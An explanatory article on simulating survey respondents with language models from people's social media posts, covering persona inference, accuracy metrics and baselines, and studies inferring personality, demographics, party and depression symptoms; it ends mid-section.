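# Simulating Survey Respondents from Their Social Media Posts: How Accurate It Is and Where It Fails

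## How a language model answers a survey for someone, and how its answers are scored

Simulating a survey respondent means having a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answer a questionnaire in place of a person. A researcher gives the model a description of someone, called a persona, and a survey question with its answer options. The model returns the option that person would probably pick. The persona may be one line of facts (a 45-year-old woman from Ohio who votes Republican) or a whole life story. A model answering from a persona is a simulated respondent, and a set of simulated respondents that stands in for a sample of people is a silicon sample. When the persona is based on extensive records of one real person, such as a long interview or hundreds of earlier survey answers, researchers usually call the simulated respondent a digital twin.

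Social media posts are another source for the persona. They take little work to gather because people have already written them, but almost nobody posts in order to answer a survey. The model therefore has to work out from the posts who the person is and what they think, a step known as persona inference.

Simulating survey respondents is attractive mostly because it saves money and time. A survey can take months and cost thousands of dollars, while *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) estimates that a simulated one takes minutes and a few paid requests to a model. Pollsters also get fewer responses than they used to, and the people who do respond are less and less like the public. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2023) proposes taking cheap, badly skewed samples of social media users, having a model turn their posts into survey-like data, and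 correcting the skew statistically.

### Where the method came from

The first silicon samples used survey records, not social media posts. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) started with real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. It turned each participant's record into a short first-person backstory covering race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance and a few other facts. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, then completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". The researchers took the probability of each candidate's name and counted a Republican vote if the Republican's probability was above one half.

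The simulated averages were close to the real ones. GPT-3 gave Donald Trump 43.2% of the vote in 2016, compared with 47.7% among the real participants, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. The simulated vote matched the individual participant's real vote in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the year. Much of this agreement probably comes from party identification, which was in the backstory. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans but between 53% and 62% among pure independents, where random guessing between two candidates would get 50%.

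Argyle and colleagues expected the spread of answers in a silicon sample to match the spread among people, but did not expect each simulated answer to match that of the person behind it. Their paper has been cited more than 1,300 times, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025). Later results have been mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies, in which some found good matches and others found that simulated samples misrepresented groups.

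In polling, a demographic persona can't show a model that opinion has changed, because a person's age, race and state are the same the week before a scandal and the week after. Cerina (2025) quotes an anonymous reviewer's objection that polling is about learning from people, now, and that a model does neither. Cerina answers the objection by using recent posts in *PoSSUM*, a procedure for polling users of X.

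### From posts to answers

Take an invented user, Dana, with four recent posts:

- "Third night shift in a row. Ward is two nurses short again."
- "Rent up $240. Might move back in with Mom in Dayton."
- "Union vote Thursday. I'm a yes, obviously."
- "Anyone know a vet who's open Sundays? Cat ate a hair tie."

**Collecting the posts.** A researcher first has to find Dana's account and decide whether it is usable. Cerina searches X for recent posts that mention the candidates, and separately for posts on trending topics, to include people who rarely post about politics. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o then judges whether each account belongs to a real person and which US state they live in. Other researchers set a minimum amount of text. For *Synthia*, Rahimzadeh, Moosavi Monazzah and colleagues (2025) used posts from Bluesky and dropped everyone with fewer than 100 posts in two years, which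 would have excluded Dana. They set this cutoff because the model tended to write thin personas or make things up when it had fewer posts. They also removed handles, links, email addresses and phone numbers, and left out replies and reposts.

**Inferring traits and views.** The model now fills in a form about Dana. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), which used shopping histories, movie reviews and old survey answers instead of posts, has a form with eleven entries, including age, education, religion, income and party. For each entry, the model picks from a closed list of options and rates how likely its choice is to be right (model-reported confidence). Cerina asks for a "speculation" score and has the model write an explanation before it chooses. The order matters because a model produces text from left to right, so an explanation written after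 the choice can only justify it.

Dana's form might list "hospital worker" as near certain and "aged 25 to 44" as likely. It might list "female" as a guess, based on most nurses being women, and "Democrat" as fairly likely, based on one union vote. There is no evidence for religion. Region is easy to get wrong because Dana's mother lives in Dayton, but the posts don't show where Dana lives.

Some methods turn a user's posts into a persona before asking the survey questions, and others skip that step. Rahimzadeh and colleagues have one model write a first-person life story from the posts, and other models answer questions from that story alone. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) use no persona in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They give the model all of a user's posts in one document and have it fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as the author, either all at once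 or one item at a time. Cerina avoids role-play by treating the model as a neutral annotator who reads an account and codes what its owner would say, and notes that nobody had systematically tested this approach against role-play.

A written persona is short and reusable, and a human can check it, but it doesn't show where its details came from. If it reads "I'm a nurse in Ohio who works night shifts", a reader can't tell that the night shifts are a fact and Ohio is a guess.

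The prompt is usually simple. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a template that opens with "You are a survey respondent, described through the following attributes", then gives the persona, the question and the permitted answers. The model returns a sentence or two of reasoning and the number of one option. A prompt can instead ask for the probability of each option. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) asks GPT-5-mini for four probabilities that sum to 1 and tells it to avoid 0 and 1 unless the persona rules out every other answer.

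For Dana the results might look like this (the numbers are as invented as the posts):

| Survey question | What the posts contain | Single answer | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should labor unions have more influence, the same, or less? | The union vote | More | 85 / 12 / 3 |
| Does the country spend too little, about enough, or too much on health? | A short-staffed ward, which is indirect | Too little | 75 / 20 / 5 |
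| Are you satisfied with your finances, more or less satisfied, or not at all? | The rent, and perhaps moving home | Not at all | 5 / 35 / 60 |
| Did you vote Democratic, Republican, or neither in 2024? | Nothing, except through the guess about union nurses | Democratic | 60 / 25 / 15 |
| Do you favor or oppose the death penalty for murder? | Nothing | Oppose | 45 / 55 |

The model answers the death penalty question anyway. Cerina's prompt requires an answer to every item, and most other prompts do the same in effect. The model's answer to such a question depends on the person's inferred demographics and on what the model has learned about people like that. In the column of single answers, "oppose" on the death penalty looks as certain as "more" on unions, and only the probabilities show the difference. This problem is common. People whom Cerina found through trending topics could be "totally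 enigmatic with respect to their politics", so the procedure fetches twice as many posts for them.

**Recording the answer.** The way a model's answer is recorded affects how well it matches the real person's. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods over 32 million simulated answers from ten open models. One popular method, which Argyle and colleagues used, is to read off the probability of each option as the model's next word. The other methods have the model write something: one option from a fixed list, a percentage for each option, or free text that the model then sorts into an option. Choosing one option from a fixed list matched individuals best on most of the surveys. On the 2017 German election, it beat next-word probabilities by 0.24 on a score from 0 to 1. It was also steadier when the researchers relabeled or reversed the options.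 The larger models' fixed-list answers still agreed with one another at 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), compared with 0.27 for next-word probabilities.

Having the model give percentages matched the shares in a group best, because single choices can exaggerate the majority. Suppose 70% of nurses think health spending is too low. A model that must pick the most likely answer for each nurse will pick "too little" every time, so 100% of the simulated sample will hold that view. Lee and colleagues saw this in a pilot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, where single choices clustered on one option and many options were never chosen.

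The researcher repeats these steps for everyone in the sample and adds up the answers. Lee and colleagues average the probabilities from 30 personas for each demographic group, choosing those the model was most confident belonged to the group. If the users differ from the public, as X users do, the researcher also uses post-stratification, which means estimating the answer for each population group separately and then weighting each group by its true share of the population.

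### Three things a simulation can get right

A simulation can be accurate in three ways, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. It can reproduce each person's own answer, the share of the sample that chooses each option regardless of who chooses it, or the relations between answers, such as whether people who distrust doctors also refuse vaccines.

Individual accuracy is the share of questions on which the simulated answer equals that person's own answer. Measuring it takes a same-person test, in which the researcher also has the real person's answers. Distribution match concerns only the shares, and the usual measure for it is total variation distance:

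TVD = ½ × Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of real people who chose option k, qₖ is the share of simulated respondents who did, and the sum runs over all options. The result is 0 when the two groups' shares are identical and 1 when no option was chosen by both groups.

Suppose six out of ten people say yes to a question. A simulation also gives six yes answers, but three are for people who said yes and three are for people who said no. It is therefore correct for three of the people who said yes and one of the four who said no, or four out of ten. Answering yes for everyone, without using any information about them, would be correct for six.

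| | Yes answers | Correct answers | Individual accuracy | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 6 of 10 | 3 yes, 1 no | 40% | ½ × (0 + 0) = 0 |
| Yes for everyone | 10 of 10 | 6 yes | 60% | ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4 |

The simulation matches the overall shares perfectly but predicts individual answers less accurately than a rule that uses no information about the respondents. It even does worse than chance, since dealing out six yeses and four noes at random would get 52% right on average (0.6² + 0.4²). A pollster who wants the topline would still prefer the simulation, but it is the worse choice for finding out what Dana thinks.

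Answering "yes" for everyone can score well on accuracy, so many studies report the F1 score. For each option, F1 is twice the number of times the simulation chose it correctly, divided by the number of times the simulation chose it plus the number of times people did. The "yes for everyone" rule scores 0.75 on yes and 0 on no, while the simulation scores 0.5 and 0.25, so both average 0.375. With two groups of equal size, random guessing scores about 0.5.

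On questions with ordered options, a near miss should score better than a distant one. If every real person says "agree", a simulation in which everyone says "strongly agree" and one in which everyone says "strongly disagree" both have a total variation distance of 1. Earth mover's distance (also called Wasserstein distance) measures how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move on average, which on a five-point scale gives 1 and 3. For individuals, the equivalent is mean absolute error, the average gap between the simulated score and the real one. All of these distances are hard to compare across surveys. Lee and colleagues got their largest total variation distances on surveys with seven options per question and their smallest where the average was about three, and they attributed part of the difference to the number of options.

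*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) points out that the correlation between twins and people can be calculated across questions, separately for each person, or across people, separately for each question. The first tends to be much higher. Nearly everyone agrees with some statements and almost no one agrees with others, so any sensible set of answers will correlate with any real person's. Only the correlation across people measures whether the simulation can distinguish Dana from her neighbor.

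A simulation can also be scored on how well it reproduces the links between answers. If five of ten people say yes to two questions and the other five say no to both, shuffling the answers to the second question keeps the shares at 50% but removes the link between the questions. Argyle and colleagues measured such links with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a complete one, and found that GPT-3's values were on average only 0.026 below the human ones. But each prediction drew on eleven true answers from the same person, which are much more help than four posts. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) argue in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that correct shares and pairwise links are not enough, since the simulated respondents may still combine their answers in ways that no real person does. They compare the distance from each real respondent to the nearest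 simulated one with the distance to the nearest other real respondent.

Giving a model more information about people can improve its estimates of a group's answer shares much more than its predictions of each person's answers. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) simulated 500 members of a Dutch survey panel and compared the results with the same people's later answers. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of a person's answers when given no personal information, and 53.1% when given a profile and the person's most relevant earlier answers. The same added information reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between simulated and real answer shares, from 0.530 to 0.306. When the researchers clustered people by their answers, the clusters of simulated respondents bore almost no relation to the real ones.

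### What to hold a score against

Whether an accuracy of 60% is good depends on how accurate one could be without the simulation. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) give a full set of comparisons for 1,052 Americans and 150 questions from the General Social Survey in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they have since rerun with the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5. Random guessing gets 35%. Giving everyone the most frequent answer (the most-common-answer baseline) gets 59.3%. A model that knows only facts such as age, sex, education and party (the demographics-only baseline) gets 60.4%, which is 1.1 points higher than giving everyone the same answer.

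Chen and colleagues add a tougher comparison that needs no language model. It is a lookup table of what people with given demographics usually answer, built from other real respondents. For simulations from posts, the most informative baseline is the same model without the posts. Di Cursi and colleagues had Gemma 7B, a small open model from 2024, predict how users score on openness to experience, on a five-point scale. Its average error was 0.49 points with the posts and 0.47 without them, so the posts did not make it more accurate on this test. Drawing scores at random from a large reference population gave an error of 0.68, and a comparison with that baseline alone would have made the posts seem helpful.

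The upper benchmark for accuracy is how consistently people repeat their own answers, called test-retest consistency. When Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions two weeks later, 79.5% of the answers were the same. It seems unfair to expect a model to predict a person's answers better than that person's own earlier answers do, so some researchers divide the model's accuracy by the person's consistency. The best simulation in that study, which used a two-hour interview and survey answers, was 72.8% accurate, or 92% of the participants' own consistency.

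Dividing accuracy by people's test-retest consistency makes it look higher, so readers need to know when a score has been divided. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital twins of about 2,000 people, puts the twins' accuracy at 87% of the test-retest benchmark. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives both that figure and the share of answers the twins got right, which is 71.7%. Division raises baseline scores too. By Park and colleagues' figures, giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75% of people's own consistency.

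A model can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so consistency is not a true upper limit. Someone who says yes to a question 80% of the time will repeat an earlier answer only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always predicts yes for that person will be right 80% of the time, for a normalized score of 118% (0.80 / 0.68).

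## How well language models infer traits from posts

Persona inference is the first step in simulating someone from their posts, and researchers can test it without asking any survey questions. They find people who have posted online and also reported the trait, such as by taking a personality test or naming their party. A model guesses the trait from the posts, and the researchers compare its guess with what the person reported.

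### Personality

Many of these tests concern the Big Five, the five broad traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated 1,000 Facebook users. The users came from MyPersonality, a Facebook app that gave people a personality test and let them donate their profiles to research. They were 24 years old on average, and 63% were women. Each had answered a 100-item questionnaire and written at least 200 status updates, averaging 17 words each. The models, both March 2023 versions, read each user's latest 200 updates in batches of 20 and rated each batch from 1 to 5 on every trait. Peters and Matz averaged the ratings across batches and three runs.

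The ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.27 on average for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. GPT-4 did best on openness (0.33) and worst on conscientiousness (0.26). These correlations are weak for judging individuals. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of 0.31 will correctly pick the more extraverted of two random users about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

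The users' friends did about as badly as the language models. Facebook friends of 68 users had filled in a questionnaire about them, and the friends' ratings correlated with the users' own scores at 0.30, though the friends answered only ten items, which probably lowered the figure. In earlier work, a program trained on labeled Facebook posts averaged a correlation of 0.37, so the language models came fairly close without any training for the task.

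Both models rated people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than people rated themselves. GPT-3.5 underrated extraversion and GPT-4 overrated it. Both also rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, differences that did not appear in the questionnaires, and missed the higher neuroticism that women did report. A correlation doesn't reveal an error that is the same for everyone, but in a silicon sample such errors don't cancel out, because they shift the whole sample, or all the women in it, in the same direction.

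Accuracy improved with more posts, but much of it was reached after 20 updates, or about 340 words, and most of the correlations came close to their maximum well before 200 updates. The correlation for conscientiousness leveled off first.

Di Cursi and colleagues studied 125 people from the same app and found no consistent benefit from longer text. They gave GPT-4 the six longest texts in growing portions and measured the error on each trait, which sometimes fell, sometimes rose, and often stayed flat. Six people are too few to settle the question. The two studies also used different measures. The other study's correlation depends on how people compare with one another, while Di Cursi and colleagues measured how far each score was from the truth. A model could get slightly better at ranking users while still placing nearly all of them in the same narrow range.

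That narrow range is visible in their results for openness. GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points on the five-point scale, but about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open. The median user scored 4.25, so a model that rates almost everyone as open will look accurate in this sample. Some of the gap is unavoidable because any cautious estimate is least accurate for unusual people. It is still a problem for surveys because researchers want to count those people too.

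Newer models have not clearly done better. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested two 2026 models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.6-Max, on PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments whose writers have known Big Five scores. With a plain prompt and a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 had an average error of 0.268, while Qwen and OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, both had 0.278. If the true scores were spread evenly over the scale, answering 0.5 for everyone would give an average error of 0.25. The true scores may not be spread that way, but errors of this size don't show that the models learned anything about the writers.

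The limit may be the posts rather than the models, since people mostly don't reveal traits such as conscientiousness when they write about everyday problems. But longer and more personal text has not helped much either. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) used 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. GPT-4.1 Mini and two other models rated the interviewees' personalities from the transcripts, and every correlation with the interviewees' own scores was below 0.30. Those scores were themselves noisy because they came from a ten-item questionnaire with only two items per trait. A review by Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology*, cites the highest correlations in this line of work, up to 0.443, from a 2024 study in which GPT-4 interviewed people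 about their personality. Interviews allow follow-up questions, which are not possible when working from old posts.

### Age, gender and class

Demographic facts look much easier to infer, at least at first. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models with web browsing, GPT-4o (2024) and o3 (2025), only the usernames of 1,384 people who had shared their Twitter accounts in a 2018 survey. The models looked up each account and chose an option for each of four traits. The researchers tried six versions of the prompt. The table gives the accuracy of the one they preferred, with the range over all six in parentheses.

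| Trait | Options | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 13–18, 19–24, 25–64, 65 and over | 72% (58–83) | 90% (69–90) |
| Gender | Female, male | 78% (60–78) | 79% (59–79) |
| Social class | Low, middle, high | 88% (76–90) | 65% (18–65) |
| Politics | Liberal, moderate, conservative | 59% (34–59) | 42% (22–42) |

Random chance is a weak baseline for these scores, most of which Alizadeh and colleagues describe as substantially above chance. The participants' median age was 33, so "25 to 64" was the right answer for a large share of them. The researchers also merged the middle three of the survey's five social classes. A program that answered "25 to 64" and "middle" for every account might do as well as the models, but the researchers don't report what it would score. The gender result is more convincing. Both models scored close to 80%, while answering "female" every time would score about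 55%, the share of women in the original survey sample.

The models may not have needed the posts to infer gender and politics, however. In a side experiment, the researchers created 48 fake accounts, 21 of which X (formerly Twitter) suspended. The suspended accounts showed only a name and a picture, yet the models were about as accurate on gender and politics for them as for the accounts with visible posts. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can be relying mostly on a person's name when it appears to be using their posts.

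Politics was the hardest trait to infer in the survey sample, even though the researchers had merged its middle categories too. GPT-4o was also significantly less accurate for conservatives than for liberals and moderates. The same difference in a silicon sample would cause errors in both the number of conservatives and the answers attributed to them.

Without names and pictures, language models can often infer little about a post's author. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports a test in which models had to infer an author's demographics from the text of a post alone. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini refused for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the trait. Claude usually answered, but there was little evidence that any of the models did better than guessing the most common category, and on six of the traits accuracy was no higher than that baseline.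 Refusals can also bias a sample, because the posts a model answers for are unlikely to be typical.

Inferring traits from a single post is hard, and a few minutes of activity give a model more information. Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026), in *The Neighborhood*, had people spend at least five minutes on a simulated social network, where they filled in a profile, posted, commented and liked things. GPT-4o then guessed their gender correctly 78% of the time and their age group 43% of the time. Participants also rated how accurate their profiles were, and the ratings rose only slightly with the amount of activity (a rank correlation of 0.093). Above 25 actions, the trend no longer held. The researchers suggest that the most active people were often just liking one post after another, which filled the prompt with material that revealed little about them.

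Yu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that they trained on labeled Reddit posts. GPT-4o was slightly better at inferring gender (76% against 72%) and far worse at inferring age (41% against 66%). They tested GPT-4o on only 100 posts, so the exact differences are uncertain. One likely reason for the age gap is that RoBERTa learned from its training how old people in the dataset tend to be, and GPT-4o didn't have that information.

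### Political alignment

The most detailed study of persona inference concerns party. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on two American sites. (This is a different Lee from the one who built personas out of shopping histories.)

The first site was Debate.org, where two users argue for and against a proposition. The researchers used 3,511 people who had listed themselves as Republicans or Democrats, and treated everything a person wrote in one debate as one text. Reddit users don't list a party, so the researchers inferred it. They sampled 1,000 people each from r/Conservative and r/democrats whose comments there had more upvotes than downvotes on average, and labeled them Republican and Democratic, respectively. They collected up to 100 recent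 comments per person, left out anything from those two forums, and merged each person's comments in the same forum into one text.

The models read one text at a time, had to choose either "Republican" or "Democratic", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On single texts, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing. Llama scored 0.619 on Debate.org and 0.534 on Reddit. These are poor results, and on the nonpolitical Debate.org texts GPT-4o was no better, within the margin of error, than a simple word-counting classifier trained on the site's own data.

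GPT-4o's confidence ratings help separate its reliable guesses from its unreliable ones, a difference the average score doesn't show. F1 was above 0.8 for guesses with the highest rating but only around 0.5, too low to be useful, for those with the lowest. Dana's post about voting yes for the union might get a 4 or 5, while the one about the cat and the hair tie should get a 1.

This may not carry over to other traits. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier work in which ChatGPT-4's confidence in its personality guesses had little to do with their accuracy. How well confidence tracks accuracy also varies by model. Lin and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. With a plain prompt on the Reddit data, the error was 0.109 for GPT-5.4 and 0.275 for OLMo-3-7B. The two models were about equally inaccurate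 on personality, but GPT-5.4's confidence ratings better indicated which of its guesses to trust. Calibration matters for methods that choose personas by the model's confidence in their demographics.

#### Combining a user's texts

Most people in the study had written several texts, and the guesses often conflicted. Lee, Kim and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one party per person. Suppose a model reads five texts by one user and guesses Republican for three, with confidence 1, 1 and 2, and Democratic for two, with confidence 5 and 4.

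| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 Republican, 2 Democratic | Republican |
| Confidence-weighted average | Republican share of all confidence points: (1 + 1 + 2) / (1 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 4) = 4/13 = 0.31, which rounds to 0 (Democratic) | Democratic |
| Maximum confidence | Majority vote among the texts with the highest rating, here the single text rated 5 | Democratic |

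The two confidence methods can give different results. With seven Republican guesses at confidence 2 and one Democratic guess at confidence 5, the weighted average is 14/19, or 0.74, so the result is Republican. The maximum-confidence method uses only the most confident guess, so its result is Democratic.

Maximum confidence did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text. On Reddit text from nonpolitical forums, it raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.606 for single texts to 0.799 for users. On nonpolitical Debate.org text, F1 rose only from 0.619 to 0.685.

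On the nonpolitical Reddit forums, the average user had 21 texts and the method kept 2.4 of them. Discarding the rest helps a lot because guesses made at the lowest confidence are close to coin flips, and counting them outweighs the few informative texts. If 19 of a user's 21 texts are coin flips and the other two each point to the right party 85% of the time, a majority vote over all 21 will be right about 62% of the time. Using only those two, and tossing a coin if they disagree, will be right 85% of the time.

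When Peters and Matz inferred personality, they averaged every batch equally, and the benefit of more posts soon faded. A longer record helps with inferring party mainly because it gives the model more chances to find one revealing text. The Reddit results weakly support this. To compare GPT-4o with trained classifiers, Lee, Kim and colleagues also scored it on a fifth of the data at a time. The same method then got 0.689 on nonpolitical text, compared with 0.799 on the full data, probably because each user had fewer texts to pick from.

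#### What people post about

Some topics reveal a user's party much more than others. Using maximum confidence, GPT-4o scored 0.750 on political debates on Debate.org and 0.829 on political forums on Reddit. On Debate.org, religion was almost as revealing (0.742), followed by science (0.698) and health (0.687). Scores were low for sports, music, fashion and movies. The topic rankings were similar across the two models and somewhat less similar across the two sites, so they probably reflect the topics more than the quirks of one model.

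The researchers' explanation is that some topics resemble politics in their language, and some attract people who also argue about politics and use the same vocabulary there. Across Debate.org's 22 nonpolitical topics, F1 correlated at 0.57 with similarity in wording to politics and at 0.63 with the overlap in users. The two factors are hard to separate because politically active people make any topic sound more political.

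Individual words showed the same pattern. GPT-4o was most confident about texts containing words such as "tax", "abortion", "climate", "Tesla", "boomer" and "Taylor Swift". It was least confident about texts containing "penny", "foods" or "space". Some of the words linked to high confidence were much more common in one party. For example, Democrats on Reddit used "Taylor Swift" much more often than Republicans did. But both parties used "abortion" about equally often, so the model must have used what people said about it.

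Some of this "nonpolitical" text came from forums with political themes. GPT-4o sorted the Reddit forums by their descriptions, and every forum it did not label as politics counted as general, including r/MarchAgainstNazis (society), r/FOXNEWS (news) and r/Jordan_Peterson_Memes (humor). To check for this, Lee, Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to remove texts that looked political. In the half of the data they had set aside for the check, GPT-4o's F1 for Reddit users was 0.722, still well above chance. However, the classifier's F1 at telling political forums from the rest was only 0.673, so some political text probably remained, and the true figure for people who never discuss politics may be lower still.

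The accuracy of a silicon sample depends on what the people it simulates post about. A model can predict party fairly well for someone who argues about religion or taxes, but much less accurately for someone who only discusses football, even though people like that also vote and answer surveys.

#### Who is missing from the test

The Reddit labels are reasonable for the users who have them. Five of the study's researchers read 50 well-received comments from the two partisan forums and guessed which side each commenter was on. Individually, they were right 85% of the time, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. GPT-4o was also about equally accurate whether a user's comments were mildly or extremely popular.

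The Reddit labels cover only people who comment in r/Conservative or r/democrats and win approval there. These people are committed partisans, or at least write like them, so the data leaves out moderates, independents and people who avoid politics. The Debate.org data has a milder version of the same problem, because the study used only people who had chosen to list one of the two parties, about 8% of the site's debaters.

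Both tests therefore had the model choose between two parties for people who all belonged to one of them, whereas the public includes people with no party. If a model is right about 80% of partisans and a third of the sample has no party, a forced choice is right for only 53% of the whole sample (0.8 × 2/3), since either answer is wrong for an independent. Confidence ratings might identify some independents, but the study had none in its sample to test this. Alizadeh and colleagues included moderates and checked predictions against self-reported politics, and their two models had accuracies of 59% and 42%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but these lower figures are probably closer to what a pollster would get. GPT-3's simulations of voters were also much less accurate for independents than for strong partisans, even though the prompts included each person's party.

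### From a correct label to an answer

Even if the model infers Dana's party correctly, most of Dana's survey answers remain uncertain, because members of a party disagree with one another. If 70% of Democrats favor a policy and 70% of Republicans oppose it, predictions based on a person's party will be right 70% of the time. If the model has to infer party from posts and does so correctly for 80% of people, accuracy falls to 62% (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). Party is less useful on questions where the parties differ less. If 60% of both parties give the same answer, predicting that answer will be right 60% of the time whether or not the model knows the person's party.

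Real surveys contain many questions of the second kind. In the study by Park and colleagues, a model given participants' demographics and party was only about one percentage point more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. The participants reported these facts themselves, so they contained no inference errors. A model that inferred the same facts from posts and used nothing else should gain no more than that.

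Models can also fail to answer in line with a personality label, even when the label is correct. In one experiment, Di Cursi and colleagues gave each model a user's true Big Five scores instead of posts and had it fill in a personality questionnaire to match. This should be close to the easiest possible case, because the questionnaire measures the same traits given in the prompt, while questions about the death penalty or the health budget are much less closely related to them. GPT-4 did well for extraversion and neuroticism and less evenly for the other three traits. For people with very low or very high scores, the three small open models often gave answers that were too close to average.

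Reducing posts to a label can also discard answers to survey questions. Dana's post about the union vote is direct evidence of how Dana would answer the survey's union question, whatever Dana's party is. If the persona includes only "Democrat, probably a nurse", the model has to guess a view that Dana had already stated.

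## Studies that compare people's posts with their own survey answers

To test whether social media posts can replace a questionnaire, researchers need people who have both posted online and answered the questions. A model predicts each person's answers from their posts, and the researchers count how many it gets right. The idea predates chatbots. In *Predicting Responses to Psychological Questionnaires from Participants' Social Media Posts*, Vu, Abdurahman and colleagues (2020) proposed predicting a participant's answers from their posts and the wording of the question.

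No published study appears to have used a current model to predict people's opinion survey answers from their posts and then checked the predictions against their own answers. Jia and colleagues scored GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 against people's own answers, but gave the models background facts and earlier survey answers instead of posts. The closest recent work uses posts to fill in a depression questionnaire. A 2024 study of Turkish voters used models that are now old, and a 2021 American study used human readers instead of models.

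### A depression questionnaire filled in from Reddit posts

The Beck Depression Inventory-II has 21 questions on symptoms such as tiredness, loss of appetite and feelings of worthlessness. For each question, people choose a statement scored from 0 (no symptom) to 3 (severe). Between 2019 and 2021, eRisk, a research competition on detecting health risks from online text, released three small sets of Reddit histories (20, 70 and 80 users) with the same users' completed questionnaires.

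In *Are LLMs effective psychological assessors?*, Ravenda, Bahrainian and colleagues (2025) searched each user's history for the posts closest in meaning to each possible answer. A model then read those posts and chose a score. The researchers tried six models and several search methods on the 2019 users, then ran the best combinations on the 70 users from 2020. The table shows how often the models chose the user's own answer, and how often the total score put the user in the right category (minimal, mild, moderate or severe).

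| Method, 2020 users | Same answer | Same severity category |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning in writing first (two search methods) | 41.8–41.9% | 32.9–42.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answering directly | 39.5% | 47.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 70B, answering directly | 38.8% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, answering directly | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| Best earlier system on each measure | 39.0% | 50.0% |
| Calling everyone "mild" | – | 32.9% |

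Random guessing among four options would match 25% of the answers, so the posts probably helped. But the best result was only about three points higher than an earlier system's. The earlier systems had an advantage, though, because their developers had trained them on the 2019 users, while the language models had no training for the task.

Claude matched the most answers when it reasoned first, yet in one version it placed people in the right category no more often than calling everyone "mild" would have. Errors on single questions can cancel out or add up in the total. The predicted totals were off by an average of 10 to 12 points out of 63, which is more than the nine-point width of the "mild" category. The results also depend on the category limits, which eRisk takes from an older edition of the questionnaire. When Ravenda and colleagues used the current edition's limits, the same version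 of Claude placed 50.0% of people in the right category instead of 32.9%, with the same answers.

#### What counts as evidence

A post can seem to describe a symptom without being about the person who wrote it. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026) describes a Reddit user who works at a mental health clinic and wrote that the children there "get really violent". The paper's model at first classified this as evidence of the user's own agitation. In another case, it classified a user's remark about not knowing much about taxes as a sign of worthlessness.

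They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model that Google released in 2025, and split the work into steps:

1. The model extracts the shortest first-person passage in each post that expresses a symptom, and a program checks that the passage really occurs in the post.
2. A selection step drops repetitive passages and keeps a small, varied set for each question.
3. The model judges whether the passages describe the user's own state. If they clearly don't, the answer is 0.
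4. Otherwise, the model picks a score from 0 to 3.

If the first step finds no passages for a question, the method leaves it blank. Most survey simulations would give an answer anyway, as with Dana and the death penalty. Blanks were common even though these users wrote a lot (the 20 users from 2019 had about 520 posts each). The model found passages for 327 of the 420 answers it could have predicted in 2019, or 78%, and for 64% in each of the other two years.

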